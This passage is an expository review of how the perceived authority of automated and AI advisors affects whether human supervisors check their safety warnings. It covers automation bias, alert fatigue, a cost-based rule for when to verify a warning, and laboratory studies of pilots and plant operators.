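# How the perceived authority of an AI advisor affects whether people check its safety warnings

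## Warnings, checking and authority: what is being asked

Many automated systems warn people of danger. Cockpit computers warn of engine fires, prescribing software warns of harmful drug combinations, and newer AI systems warn of guns on camera feeds or of computer commands that would destroy data. The warning (an "alert" or "alarm" in some fields) usually goes to a human supervisor, whose job is to check it before acting on it or dismissing it. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have studied how well supervisors do that job. The way supervisors check warnings may depend on how much authority they see in the system, meaning how strongly they feel it should be believed or obeyed.

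In a hypothetical case, the night supervisor of a refrigerated warehouse gets a message at two in the morning warning of an ammonia leak in the compressor room. She could check it with the pressure gauge on the ammonia line, the handheld gas detector by the door, or the camera in the room. Stopping the compressors and clearing the building will spoil part of the stock, but ignoring a real leak could kill someone.

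She can evacuate immediately, based on the message alone. She can read the gauge and look at the camera before deciding; this is checking, or verification, which means consulting evidence other than the warning itself. She can dismiss the message without looking, perhaps because it is the fifth this month. On nights when no warning appears, she can take the silence as an all-clear and stop reading the gauge. Any of these responses might be sensible, depending on how many of the system's warnings are true and how much time and effort it takes her to check the gauge.

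### Names for the ways it goes wrong

Trusting an automated system too much is usually called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research by an international group of experts, defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots in the 1990s, place the error earlier, in using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. So under the report's definition, the warehouse supervisor has a steady gauge reading but gives it too little weight, while under Mosier's she may never have read the gauge.

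Automation bias leads to two sorts of error. A commission error is following a wrong warning or instruction despite available evidence against it, as when an operator evacuates because of an ammonia leak warning while the gauge is steady. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not warn of it, as when ammonia escapes and the gauge drops, but the operator does nothing because no warning appears. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell et al., 2017) found both among final-year medical students using a simulated prescribing system. The students acted on clinically incorrect alerts and failed to notice prescribing errors when no alert appeared. Correct alerts, however, sharply reduced prescribing errors, so a student who ignored the system altogether would have lost that benefit.

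Both errors require that contrary evidence was within reach. If the warehouse had no gauge, detector or camera, evacuating on a false warning would be a mistake but not a sign of bias. It is harder to settle how accessible the evidence must be. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (*Philosophy & Technology*), Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) propose that evidence is accessible if someone with the expertise of the role could, with full mental effort, recognise that it contradicts the system. Evidence does not count as accessible if getting it would take the operator an unreasonable amount of time or work. They apply this rule to Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets. Analysts often approved its targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes in a few seconds each. Other writers have called this automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues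 regard it as wrongful use of the system to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets. Similarly, if a warehouse supervisor's employer leaves her no time to read the gauge, her failure to read it is poor evidence of what supervisors are inclined to do.

Complacency is closely related. In a 2010 review that Jovchevski and colleagues draw on, Parasuraman and Manzey described it by its effect: people detect fewer malfunctions when automation runs the task than when they control it by hand.

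Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a patient-safety primer written for a US health agency, describes how busy workers become desensitised to warnings and then ignore them or respond badly. The causes include the number of warnings (monitors in one hospital's intensive care units produced 187 per patient per day) and the triviality of most of them. Clinicians who have learned to ignore trivial warnings may ignore critical ones too.

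An authority gradient is the difference in status between members of a team. The term comes from aviation. It entered medicine through the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*, according to *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*. *Authority Gradients*, an aviation-safety reference article, calls the gradient steep where one person holds most of the power and shallow where others have a real part in decisions. On a steep gradient, the junior person may see a problem and keep quiet. *Investigating voice in action teams*, a review of research on speaking up, treats status gaps as significant barriers, including those between first officers and captains and between nurses and physicians. Willingness to speak up also depends on the problem. According to *Conflict in intensive care units*, 71% of medical trainees would raise a safety threat with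 a senior physician, but only 20% would raise unprofessional behaviour.

All of that research concerns authority between people. It is an open question whether a machine can hold the senior position in such a gradient. Trainees keep quiet partly because they fear conflict and retribution, whereas any reprimand involving a leak detector would come from the employer who installed it, not the device.

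### Failing to look, and looking but following anyway

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias by how the operator treats contrary evidence. In the weak form, the operator acts on the system's output, or on the absence of a warning, without trying to verify it, as when the warehouse supervisor evacuates without reading the gauge. In the strong form, she reads the gauge, sees that the pressure is steady, and still evacuates on the system's instruction. They treat the weak form as close to complacency and plausibly as negligence. The strong form involves epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

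Their main example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own independent assessment. The change improved the estimate in 29 of these cases. In the other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, the expert had been right and accepted wrong advice.

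This deference may not have been bias. An expert who doubts her own judgement and has found the system reliable before may be rational to defer to it, and the experiment did not control for confidence. A sceptic could go further and argue that, if we exclude everyone who deferred out of honest self-doubt, strong automation bias covers only people who are sure the system is wrong and follow it anyway, and that there may be very few of them.

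Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when reliance matches what the system can do, regardless of how users feel about their own ability. They imagine a loan officer who judges an applicant with irregular income to be probably creditworthy, but without much confidence. He then defers to a scoring system that labels the applicant high-risk, although he knows that its data contain too few people with that kind of income. His self-doubt does not justify ignoring what he knows about the system. They also cite a game experiment in which merely labelling advice as AI-generated made players more likely to act against their own assessment.

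The reply succeeds for the loan officer, who has a particular reason to distrust the system in the case before him. It is less convincing for the pathologists, because calibration is judged over many cases, and anyone who sensibly follows a better judge will sometimes follow that judge into a mistake. The pathologists can still be faulted because adopting the AI's estimate hurt more often than it helped. With a somewhat better system, the same readiness to defer would have helped more often than it hurt. Whether strong deference is an error therefore depends partly on how often the system is wrong, and in an experiment the researchers may set that rate.

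The two forms are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that there is little evidence on whether people who make commission errors weigh the sources wrongly or fail to take in what they have looked at. A supervisor who glances at the gauge because the procedure requires it, but doesn't register the reading, fits neither form well.

### Where the authority comes from

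*Authority Gradients* notes that authority in human teams can come from rank, role, ability or force of character. For a system that issues warnings, it helps to separate how expert people believe it is, whether an institution backs it, and whether it has the formal power to decide, because these affect checking at different points.

Believed expertise is the supervisor's opinion that the system is better than she is at detecting leaks. People often form such opinions before using a system. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin. The way a system communicates may also add to its believed expertise, as force of character does for a person. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that generative models' fluent, assured language conveys more confidence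 than their output deserves, though none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

Institutional backing is different because it can influence even someone who thinks the system is mediocre. Jovchevski and colleagues report a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers on tools such as COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Many did not think the tools particularly reliable but still preferred to use them, because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk attached to their decisions. The pressure is harsher with NarxCare, a system that gives American doctors guidance on prescribing. A physician who departs from its recommendations risks being flagged as an "overprescriber" and, in the worst case, losing the licence to practise. Jovchevski and colleagues do not class this as automation bias, which seems right, because a doctor who complies for this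 reason has not misjudged the evidence and correctly sees the risk of acting on it.

Authority can also mean the formal power to decide. In the warehouse, the supervisor has this power and the system only advises. The owners could instead have the system stop the compressors itself, or require a manager's permission to dismiss a warning. One person can easily have the power to decide while another has the evidence. *Conflict in intensive care units* notes that the trainees and junior clinicians who are most continuously at the bedside have limited authority to decide.

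Suppose the warehouse owners want more checking. If the supervisor skips the gauge because she thinks the system is nearly infallible, telling her accurately how often its warnings are false may change her mind. That won't help if she already knows the system is unreliable and follows it to protect her job. In that case, she needs a guarantee that nobody will punish her for reasonably dismissing a warning. And if she has no power to dismiss warnings, reading the gauge is of little use until someone gives her a way to stop the shutdown.

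Believing that an AI is an expert may also affect checking less than one would expect. Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that automation bias comes from people saving mental effort and has little to do with belief in the authority of machines. They found only a fairly weak link between commission errors and the belief that computers make better decisions. In their earlier work, such beliefs had strongly predicted whether people followed recommendations that contradicted the available information. They attributed the difference to how hard the contrary evidence was to get. It was easily accessible in the earlier work, so people's beliefs about the computer determined whether they complied. When people have to look for evidence, their willingness to make the effort matters more.

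If Skitka and colleagues are right, perceived authority mostly affects what supervisors do after they have seen the gauge, and has much less effect on whether they walk over to it. It would then be mainly a cause of strong automation bias. But the two explanations can't be fully separated, because supervisors who think highly of a system can more easily justify not making the effort to check it.

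### Agreement and checking

The evidence on how people treat warnings seems contradictory. In experiments, people often accept wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Yet in ordinary hospital work, according to PSNet, clinicians override the vast majority of warnings from their order-entry systems, including "critical" ones.

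The experiments also do not all agree with each other. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them, and who may have had no incentive to review the recommendations properly.

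Some of the contradiction probably comes from real differences between laboratories and wards in how many warnings arrive and how many of them are true. Some of it comes from what researchers count. If two warehouse supervisors evacuate on the same false warning, one without looking at the gauge and the other after reading it and deciding to trust the warning instead, a log of evacuations has identical entries for both. Nor does the log show whether a supervisor who dismissed a warning looked carefully at the camera first or dismissed it by reflex.

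| What the supervisor does | A record of agreement contains | A record of checking contains |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the warning without looking | Agreement | No check |
| Looks, then decides | Agreement or disagreement | A check |
| Dismisses the warning without looking | Disagreement | No check |
| Takes silence as an all-clear | Nothing, unless someone tests for missed problems | No check |

Many studies record only whether people agreed with the advice, not whether they checked it. *What is Human in Judgment?* coded every case of following incorrect advice as automation bias. Its harder rounds completely hid one feature, so participants could not verify the advice visually, and following incorrect advice in those rounds cannot be a failure to check.

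*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, counts only cases in which someone first judges correctly and then follows wrong advice, a stricter measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. This isolates the effect of the advice much better. But it requires people to examine the evidence before they see the advice, whereas a real warning usually comes first and the supervisor must then decide whether to examine anything. The measure therefore gives good evidence of strong automation bias but can hardly detect the weak form.

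To measure checking, researchers have to record what people consulted. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based personnel selection, logged the time participants spent on each level of information, their clicks and the pages they opened. Total time or clicks mean little unless one knows which pages held the information that could expose a wrong recommendation. In one task, participants told about system errors seem to have checked less than the control group if one looks at their average time on one level, which was 121 seconds against 234. But they spent longer on that level's detail pages, 74 seconds against 48, and clicked nearly twice as often there. The figures also varied widely within each group.

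## When a warning is worth checking

More checking can make things worse. Reading the gauge takes the warehouse supervisor away from other work and, if the leak is real, gives the ammonia more time to spread. With a few simplifying assumptions, one can combine the chance that the warning is true, the losses from each possible mistake and the losses from checking into a rule for when she should check.

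### How often a warning is true

The predictive value of a warning system, written q here, is the share of its warnings that are true. People easily confuse it with accuracy, but a very accurate system can have a low predictive value. Three quantities determine it. The base rate p is the share of all cases in which the danger is present. The detection rate h is the share of dangerous cases in which the system gives a warning, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of safe cases in which it gives one anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

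q = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Here hp is the share of all cases that produce a true warning, and f(1 − p) is the share that produce a false one.

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 has a leak, and the detector catches 99% of leaks and flags 1% of safe cases. In 100,000 cases, it will catch 99 of the 100 leaks and flag 999 of the 99,900 safe cases. Of these 1,098 warnings, 99, or about 9%, are true. The detector is right in 99% of all cases, but most of its warnings are false because safe cases are so much more common than leaks. For half of the warnings to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

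Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly go off when no collision is coming. Wickens and Colcombe write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that well over half of the alarms from some air traffic control systems may be false. These false alarms are partly a design choice. Designers decide how much evidence of danger should trigger a warning, and they usually set the threshold low because they assume that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

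The same system can also have different predictive values in different places. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used a simulated chemical plant whose alarm caught 80% of faulty products and flagged 40% of good ones. They varied the share of alarms that were true between 10% and 90% by changing only how common the faults were. So the supervisor can't tell from a seller's accuracy figure how far to believe a warning in her own building. If her employer replaces the old pipes and leaks become rarer, a larger share of the detector's warnings will be false.

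### The checking rule

When other evidence is within reach, a person can act on a warning at once, ignore it, or check it first. Let A be the cost of acting on a false warning (in the warehouse, mostly spoiled stock). Let D be how much worse it is to ignore a real leak than to evacuate for it, and let c be the cost of a check. Assume for now that the check always gives the right answer and that the danger will not strike while it is under way. The average costs are then:

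- (1 − q)A for acting unchecked, since a share 1 − q of warnings are false
- qD for ignoring the warning
- c for checking, whatever the predictive value

Checking is cheaper than ignoring when q is above c/D, and cheaper than acting when q is below 1 − c/A. It is therefore the best option when:

c/D < q < 1 − c/A

Medicine has had a rule of this form for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two threshold probabilities for a doctor who suspects a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is between them.

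Suppose a check carries a loss of 1, a needless evacuation 10 and an ignored leak 1,000. The supervisor should then check whenever the predictive value is between 0.1% and 90%, and the true value of 9% is well within that range. The table shows what she will do if she applies the rule correctly but with different beliefs about q.

| Her estimate of q | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of ignoring | Cost of checking | What she does | What it really costs on average |
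|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (correct) | 9 | 90 | 1 | Checks | 1 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 990 | 1 | Acts unchecked | 9 |
| 0.05% | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Ignores | 90 |

The supervisor in the second row takes "99% accurate" to mean that 99% of warnings are true. If that were correct, she would be right to skip the gauge. The supervisor in the third row has come to believe that the warnings are almost never true. Experience could reasonably lead her to this belief, because with a predictive value of 9%, there is about a 15% chance that 20 independent warnings in a row will all be false. Both mistakes lead to skipped checks, but with these costs the second is ten times as expensive. Training that stopped people from trusting the detector too much but left them ignoring it would therefore make things worse.

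The range in which checking is best is wide here because the loss from a check is small compared with the loss from either mistake. The range narrows as the loss from a check grows, and with these figures it disappears once that loss exceeds about 9.9. The choice is then between acting on the warning and ignoring it, and acting is better whenever q is above about 1%. A supervisor with no gauge, detector or camera should therefore evacuate on every warning, even though about ten in eleven are false.

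### When checking takes too long

Suppose a real leak has probability r of doing its damage while she checks. The expected loss from checking is then c + qrD. If r is 0.5, this is about 46, compared with 9 for evacuating at once. She should evacuate without looking at the gauge, although ignoring the warning would still be much worse.

Even a small delay can matter, since in this example acting at once becomes the better choice when r passes about 9%. With r at 0.5, checking is worthwhile only if the predictive value is between 0.2% and about 1.8%. Skipping the check is therefore not always an error. Some procedures require people to act without checking. Pilots, for example, must obey aircraft collision warnings at once. Manzey and colleagues recommend similarly binding instructions wherever people cannot check and a missed danger would be far worse than a false alarm.

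### Warnings and silence

The supervisor also has to decide what to do when the detector gives no warning. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is responding to a warning as though the danger were real, from reliance, which is taking no precautions as long as there is no warning.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should follow the predictive value of the warnings. Reliance should follow the negative predictive value, which is the share of cases without a warning that are safe. In the leak example, 98,902 of the 100,000 cases produce no warning, and only one of these hides a leak. Treating silence as safe therefore costs about 0.01 on average, while a check costs 1. With this detector, the supervisor should read the gauge after every warning but not otherwise.

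This holds only while the detector works. If its sensor fails unnoticed, the chance of a leak while the detector is silent goes back to 1 in 1,000, and the expected benefit of reading the gauge exactly equals its cost.

Designers usually have to trade compliance with warnings against reliance on silence. Wickens and Colcombe describe how a lower warning threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, which gives people less reason to comply and more reason to rely. People may not separate the two as neatly as Meyer's analysis requires. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, participants relied less on silence when more of the warnings were false, although silence was equally trustworthy in both conditions.

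### Matching trust to the system

Engineers and psychologists often discuss the same problem in terms of trust. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Poorly calibrated trust can exceed the system's capabilities (overtrust) or fall short of them (distrust). As an example of distrust, Lee and See describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

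Lee and See also ask how precisely trust follows a system's quality. If a detector gets much worse and the supervisor's trust barely changes, her trust has low resolution. Specificity is how far she distinguishes between parts of the system. It matters a great deal for warnings because someone whose trust matches the detector's overall accuracy of 99% is well calibrated overall but will badly misjudge its warnings, so she needs one level of trust for warnings and another for silence.

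Calibrated trust doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance (in a broader sense than Meyer's) as behaviour, which also depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence. A supervisor can judge the detector correctly and still not check the gauge because three other things need her attention. Trust may even matter less than the estimate of q. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, found that people who could not check alarms responded according to how often they thought the alarms were true, and that their stated trust added little.

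### How authority could change the decision

Lee and See review evidence that people respond to technology socially, and that reactions to computers can resemble reactions to human colleagues. A machine could therefore plausibly have authority, but a commanding tone may not be enough to give it any. In the work they cite, software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while submissive users tended to prefer more tentative wording. The checking rule suggests three ways authority could affect checking, each with different consequences.

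Authority may raise the supervisor's estimate of the predictive value. If she regards the detector as an expert, she may think its warnings are nearly always true, and once her estimate passes 90% she will stop reading the gauge. But a supervisor who has been ignoring warnings will start to check if her estimate rises from 0.05% to 5%. So if this is how authority works, it should reduce checking among people who already trust the system and increase it among those who ignored its warnings. Accurate figures on how often warnings are false should undo the effect.

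A high estimate of how often warnings are true can also explain why someone looks at contrary evidence and follows the warning anyway. Suppose the gauge gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether or not there is a leak. A supervisor who thinks 99% of warnings are true, and then sees a steady gauge, should still put the chance of a leak at about 84%, so she will evacuate. A supervisor who starts from the correct figure of 9% should put it at about 0.5% and dismiss the warning. The first supervisor weighs the gauge reading correctly, and her only mistake is her initial estimate.

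Authority may instead expose people to penalties for contradicting the system. Suppose the supervisor's employer reprimands her every time she dismisses a warning, even a false one, and each reprimand is equivalent to a loss of K. Checking now adds an expected loss of c + (1 − q)K, because she incurs K whenever the gauge shows that a warning is false and she dismisses it. In the example, a K of about 8.9 is enough to make acting without checking the better option for her. If K is above 10, she will evacuate even after a perfect check has shown that there is no leak. These thresholds assume that she bears the full cost of the spoiled stock. If the employer bears most of it, a much milder reprimand is enough.

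Accurate figures will not help the employee, but the effect should be weaker where nobody records dismissals. An employer that punishes people only for dismissing warnings that turn out to be true makes ignoring warnings riskier without discouraging checks, since someone with a reliable gauge can check a false warning and safely dismiss it.

People may be reluctant to contradict a system even when they have no employer to answer to. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find an error more tolerable when they made it by complying with a system than when they made it by ignoring one. They offer this as a possible explanation for why their participants checked doubtful alarms so often when the alternative was to ignore them. Another possible explanation is that the participants, who were playing operators of a chemical plant, thought that missing a fault was more dangerous.

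Finally, authority may make the supervisor feel that responsibility has moved to the system. Lee and See discuss one definition of trust that involves accepting risk by delegating responsibility for actions to another party. If she feels that the detector, or whoever installed it, is now responsible for the outcome, she may count only part of A and D but all of the effort of checking. If she counts a tenth of A and D, the burden on her is about 0.9 for acting unchecked, 9 for ignoring the warning and 1 for checking, so she evacuates without looking.

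People who hand over responsibility in this way should check less both when the advisor is silent and after it gives a warning. Making checks easier or holding people answerable for the result should affect their checking much more than giving them information about the predictive value. But a supervisor who has handed over responsibility still has no reason to evacuate once she has read a gauge and knows there is no leak, because evacuating would have drawbacks and no benefit for her.

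Any of these explanations could account for someone evacuating without checking the warning. Showing people a fully reliable gauge reading without their having to ask for it could separate some of the explanations. It should stop needless evacuations by people who had left responsibility to the system or believed its warnings too readily, but not by people who fear a reprimand more than they mind evacuating.

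### What the calculation leaves out

Real checks are imperfect but can still be worth making. If a gauge is wrong 5% of the time, checking it and following the reading gives an expected loss of about 6, which is still less than the loss from acting at once. In other cases an imperfect check may be useless because no result could change the decision. In an example from the National Academies, the probability of heart disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at 76% has little reason to order the test.

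A gauge also gives a number, not just a yes or no, and a large fall in pressure is stronger evidence than a small one. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds lead to too little testing when doctors treat graded results as just positive or negative, because the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. The same would apply to the gauge. Warnings can be graded too, and if a system distinguishes "possible leak" from "probable leak", each warning has its own predictive value.

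The rule also treats each warning separately, but in practice checks affect each other. The supervisor learns something from each check about how often the detector is right, so a check can be worth slightly more than the rule implies. A check may also disrupt more work on a busy night. In the simulation by Manzey and colleagues, a check took about eight seconds, during which participants could not do their other task. The supervisor may have only a rough idea of the base rate, since serious leaks are too rare for her to learn it from experience.

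People may not choose the option with the lowest expected loss even when they know all the figures. Some use probability matching, which means that if 80% of alarms are true, they respond to about 80% of them. If they can't tell which alarms are true, they respond correctly 68% of the time, compared with 80% if they responded to every alarm. As the system's authority increased, these people's response rate would change gradually, without the sharp cut-offs that the rule implies.

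## Laboratory experiments on following and checking

In a laboratory, researchers can decide how many warnings are true and make sure that the other evidence is always right. They can then count how often people follow a wrong warning, and sometimes record whether they looked at anything else first. Much of this work comes from two groups, one around Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier in the United States and one around Dietrich Manzey in Berlin. Nearly all of their participants were students.

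### Flying with an aid that is sometimes wrong

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, describes a simulated flight task that 80 students performed, half of them with a computer aid. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. The aid announced these events and told the student which button to press. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

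There were 100 events over eight flights. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no message for six and gave a wrong directive for the other six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Skitka counted a miss only if the student pressed nothing. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Of the 39 students in this analysis, one followed none and nine followed all six.

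The study also appeared in a journal in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of that version, gives error rates of 65% for wrong directives and 41% for unannounced events, against 3% without the aid. These match the averages in the NASA report. However, the report's discussion mistakenly puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%. It should be 59%, since they missed an average of 2.44 out of six.

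In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students with the aid did better over all 100 events than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. A student who obeyed every directive and did nothing else would have scored 88. The abstract's statement that people without the aid "out-performed" those with it is true of the events the aid got wrong or missed. Aided students got about six fewer of those events right, but about 11 more of the events where the aid was right. So the aid did net harm only if a mistake on an event it mishandled was more than about 1.8 times as bad as a mistake on an event it got right, which could easily be the case in a real cockpit.

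After the flights, the aided students underrated the aid. On average, they estimated that about 82% of its directives had been correct and that it had announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was about 94% for both. They may have rated it more highly earlier in the session, before they noticed its mistakes, but an inflated opinion of the aid can't be the whole reason they followed it.

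Under the checking rule, someone who thinks 82% of directives are correct should read the gauge unless doing so is more than 18% as bad as pressing the wrong button. Reading the gauge took the student's eyes off the moving target, and a wrong press had no consequences beyond the experiment, so even a glance may have passed that threshold. The students may have been careless, or they may have judged correctly that they had little to lose.

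Skitka also asked the students what they thought of the aid and correlated their answers with their errors. Students who followed more wrong directives agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility (a correlation of 0.66) and that it made their responses more accurate (0.59). Her table also shows that students who thought the aid had given wrong directives more often made fewer commission errors (−0.44) and fewer omission errors (−0.35). In the text, however, Skitka writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. She seems to have treated a high estimate of how often the aid was wrong as a high estimate of its reliability.

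If the table is right, students who believed in the aid more, or were readier to leave responsibility to it, tended to follow it more. The link with responsibility was somewhat stronger, but 39 students are too few to establish that it matters more. The students also answered after the flights and may have been explaining to themselves what they had just done. According to Aviation Today, people may see computers as authority figures and conform to them as they would to a person in charge. The experiment couldn't test this, because every aided student had the same aid with the same description.

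### Orders, prompts and a second person

In a second study, Skitka tried to reduce the errors. This time 144 students did the same flight task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

Each crew received one of three kinds of training. In the first, crews were told that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments. In the second, they were told that they must check every directive. In the third, they were told to check every directive and were taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the crews in each group also saw the word "Verify" next to each directive.

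Pairs followed as many wrong directives as individuals did, and the "Verify" prompt made no difference. Crews ordered to check followed 3.31 of the six wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 for crews who knew only that they could check, a difference that could be due to chance. Crews who had learned about the errors followed 2.59. The abstract of the published version, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports the same pattern.

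The best group and the group that barely improved had received the same order to check, so the explanation of the errors must have made the difference. It may have taught people to distrust their first reaction, but it may also have revealed what the experimenters were looking for, in which case the effect could fade once nobody is watching. Even the crews in the best group followed 43% of the wrong directives.

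It is not very surprising that the order and the prompt did so little, since neither made checking easier or the consequences of a wrong button press worse. Skitka describes no penalty for crews that ignored them. The result for pairs is harder to generalise because the co-pilot was busy and saw the same message on the same screen as the pilot, and so was not an independent check. In the warehouse, a colleague who read the ammonia gauge before hearing about the warning might do better.

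None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One likely reason is that a directive gives people a moment to check and a place to look, whereas to catch an event the aid has missed, they have to watch every instrument throughout the flight.

### Computer and gauges side by side

The flight task could not show whether students who followed a wrong directive had skipped the gauges (the weak form of automation bias) or had read them and believed the computer anyway (the strong form). To separate the two, Skitka ran three questionnaire studies in which each question included both readings and the reliability of both sources, so nobody had to look for them.

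In the first, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose an engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the reliability of the computer, the reliability of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they had no clear preference.

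The other two studies, with 69 students imagining a car and 61 imagining a nuclear power plant, also found averages close to zero. Skitka concluded that people do not discount gauges in favour of computers. In her view, people who follow a wrong directive usually haven't looked at the other evidence.

The conclusion is plausible but slightly stronger than the questionnaires can support. The average can be zero even when individuals lean in opposite directions, and in the airplane study the scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students regularly favoured the computer and others the gauges. More importantly, the questions stated exactly how reliable the computer was. If authority works by making people overestimate a system, a questionnaire that gives the correct figure removes the effect it is meant to detect. The studies do suggest that people have no general preference for computers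 when they are given the reliability figures and the readings.

Students in both studies also tended to prefer acting to doing nothing. In the nuclear study, one source recommended shutting down the reactor and the other indicated that all was well. Students chose the shutdown in about 68% of their choices, whichever source recommended it. The preference was stronger when an overheating reactor would have endangered people nearby. In the car study, students tended to pull over in a safe neighbourhood, but the tendency disappeared in a dangerous one. Since automated warnings usually recommend action, some of what looks like deference to a computer may be a preference for acting.

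Skitka regards this as a bias because students sometimes acted on the less reliable source. But doing so can be right when missing a danger would be bad enough. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time indicates that the reactor is overheating, while gauges that are right 90% of the time indicate that it isn't. If overheating and normal running were equally likely beforehand and the two sources err independently, the chance of overheating is about 31%. The students should then shut the reactor down if ignoring a real danger is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown, and most people would think it far worse than that.

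### Crying wolf

Skitka's aid was usually right, but when most warnings are false, people tend to respond to them slowly or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

A slower response to an alert is not always worse. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while watching for aircraft on a collision course, using an alert that was wrong in a quarter of cases. In one experiment the alert's errors were split evenly between false alarms and misses, and in the other it gave four false alarms for every miss. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. Wickens and Colcombe had expected that waiting might improve accuracy, because the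 longer a pilot watches two aircraft, the clearer it becomes whether they will collide.

The experiments by Manzey and colleagues covered a wider range of predictive values. In the first, 56 students controlled the quality of containers in the simulated chemical plant and could not check the alarms. They practised on 100 containers and then saw the alarm's true error rates. During the experiment they also ordered chemicals, which involved simple arithmetic. They earned two points for each right decision about a container, lost two for each wrong one, and earned 1.5 for each correct order.

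With these points and no way to check, a student should respond to every alarm if more than half are true and to none if fewer than half are. In the groups where 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 students in groups where at most half were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to nearly all. Where 10% of alarms were true, students responded to about 16% of all alarms by the second half of the experiment.

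The scoring rewarded students for ignoring alarms that were mostly false, and groups with less believable alarms also completed more orders. The cry-wolf effect was therefore largely sensible in this setting. It would be dangerous in a real plant, where a missed fault can do far more harm than a needless repair. The effect can occur without habit or carelessness, so telling people to take every alarm seriously may not change much while most alarms are false and nobody can check them.

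Wiczorek and Manzey's finding that stated trust added little to people's estimates of the alarms in predicting their responses appears to rest on the same 56 students. The share of alarms a student responded to correlated at 0.65 with the share the student thought were true, and at 0.35 with stated trust.

But the measure of trust was weak. Students marked their trust on a single line, and the average was lowest where 50% of alarms were true and higher at both extremes. Some students may have taken "trust" to mean knowing what to expect, and an alarm that is false nine times out of ten is predictable. The students also couldn't check the alarms, so the result can't rule out that trust affects whether people check.

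### When people can check the alarm

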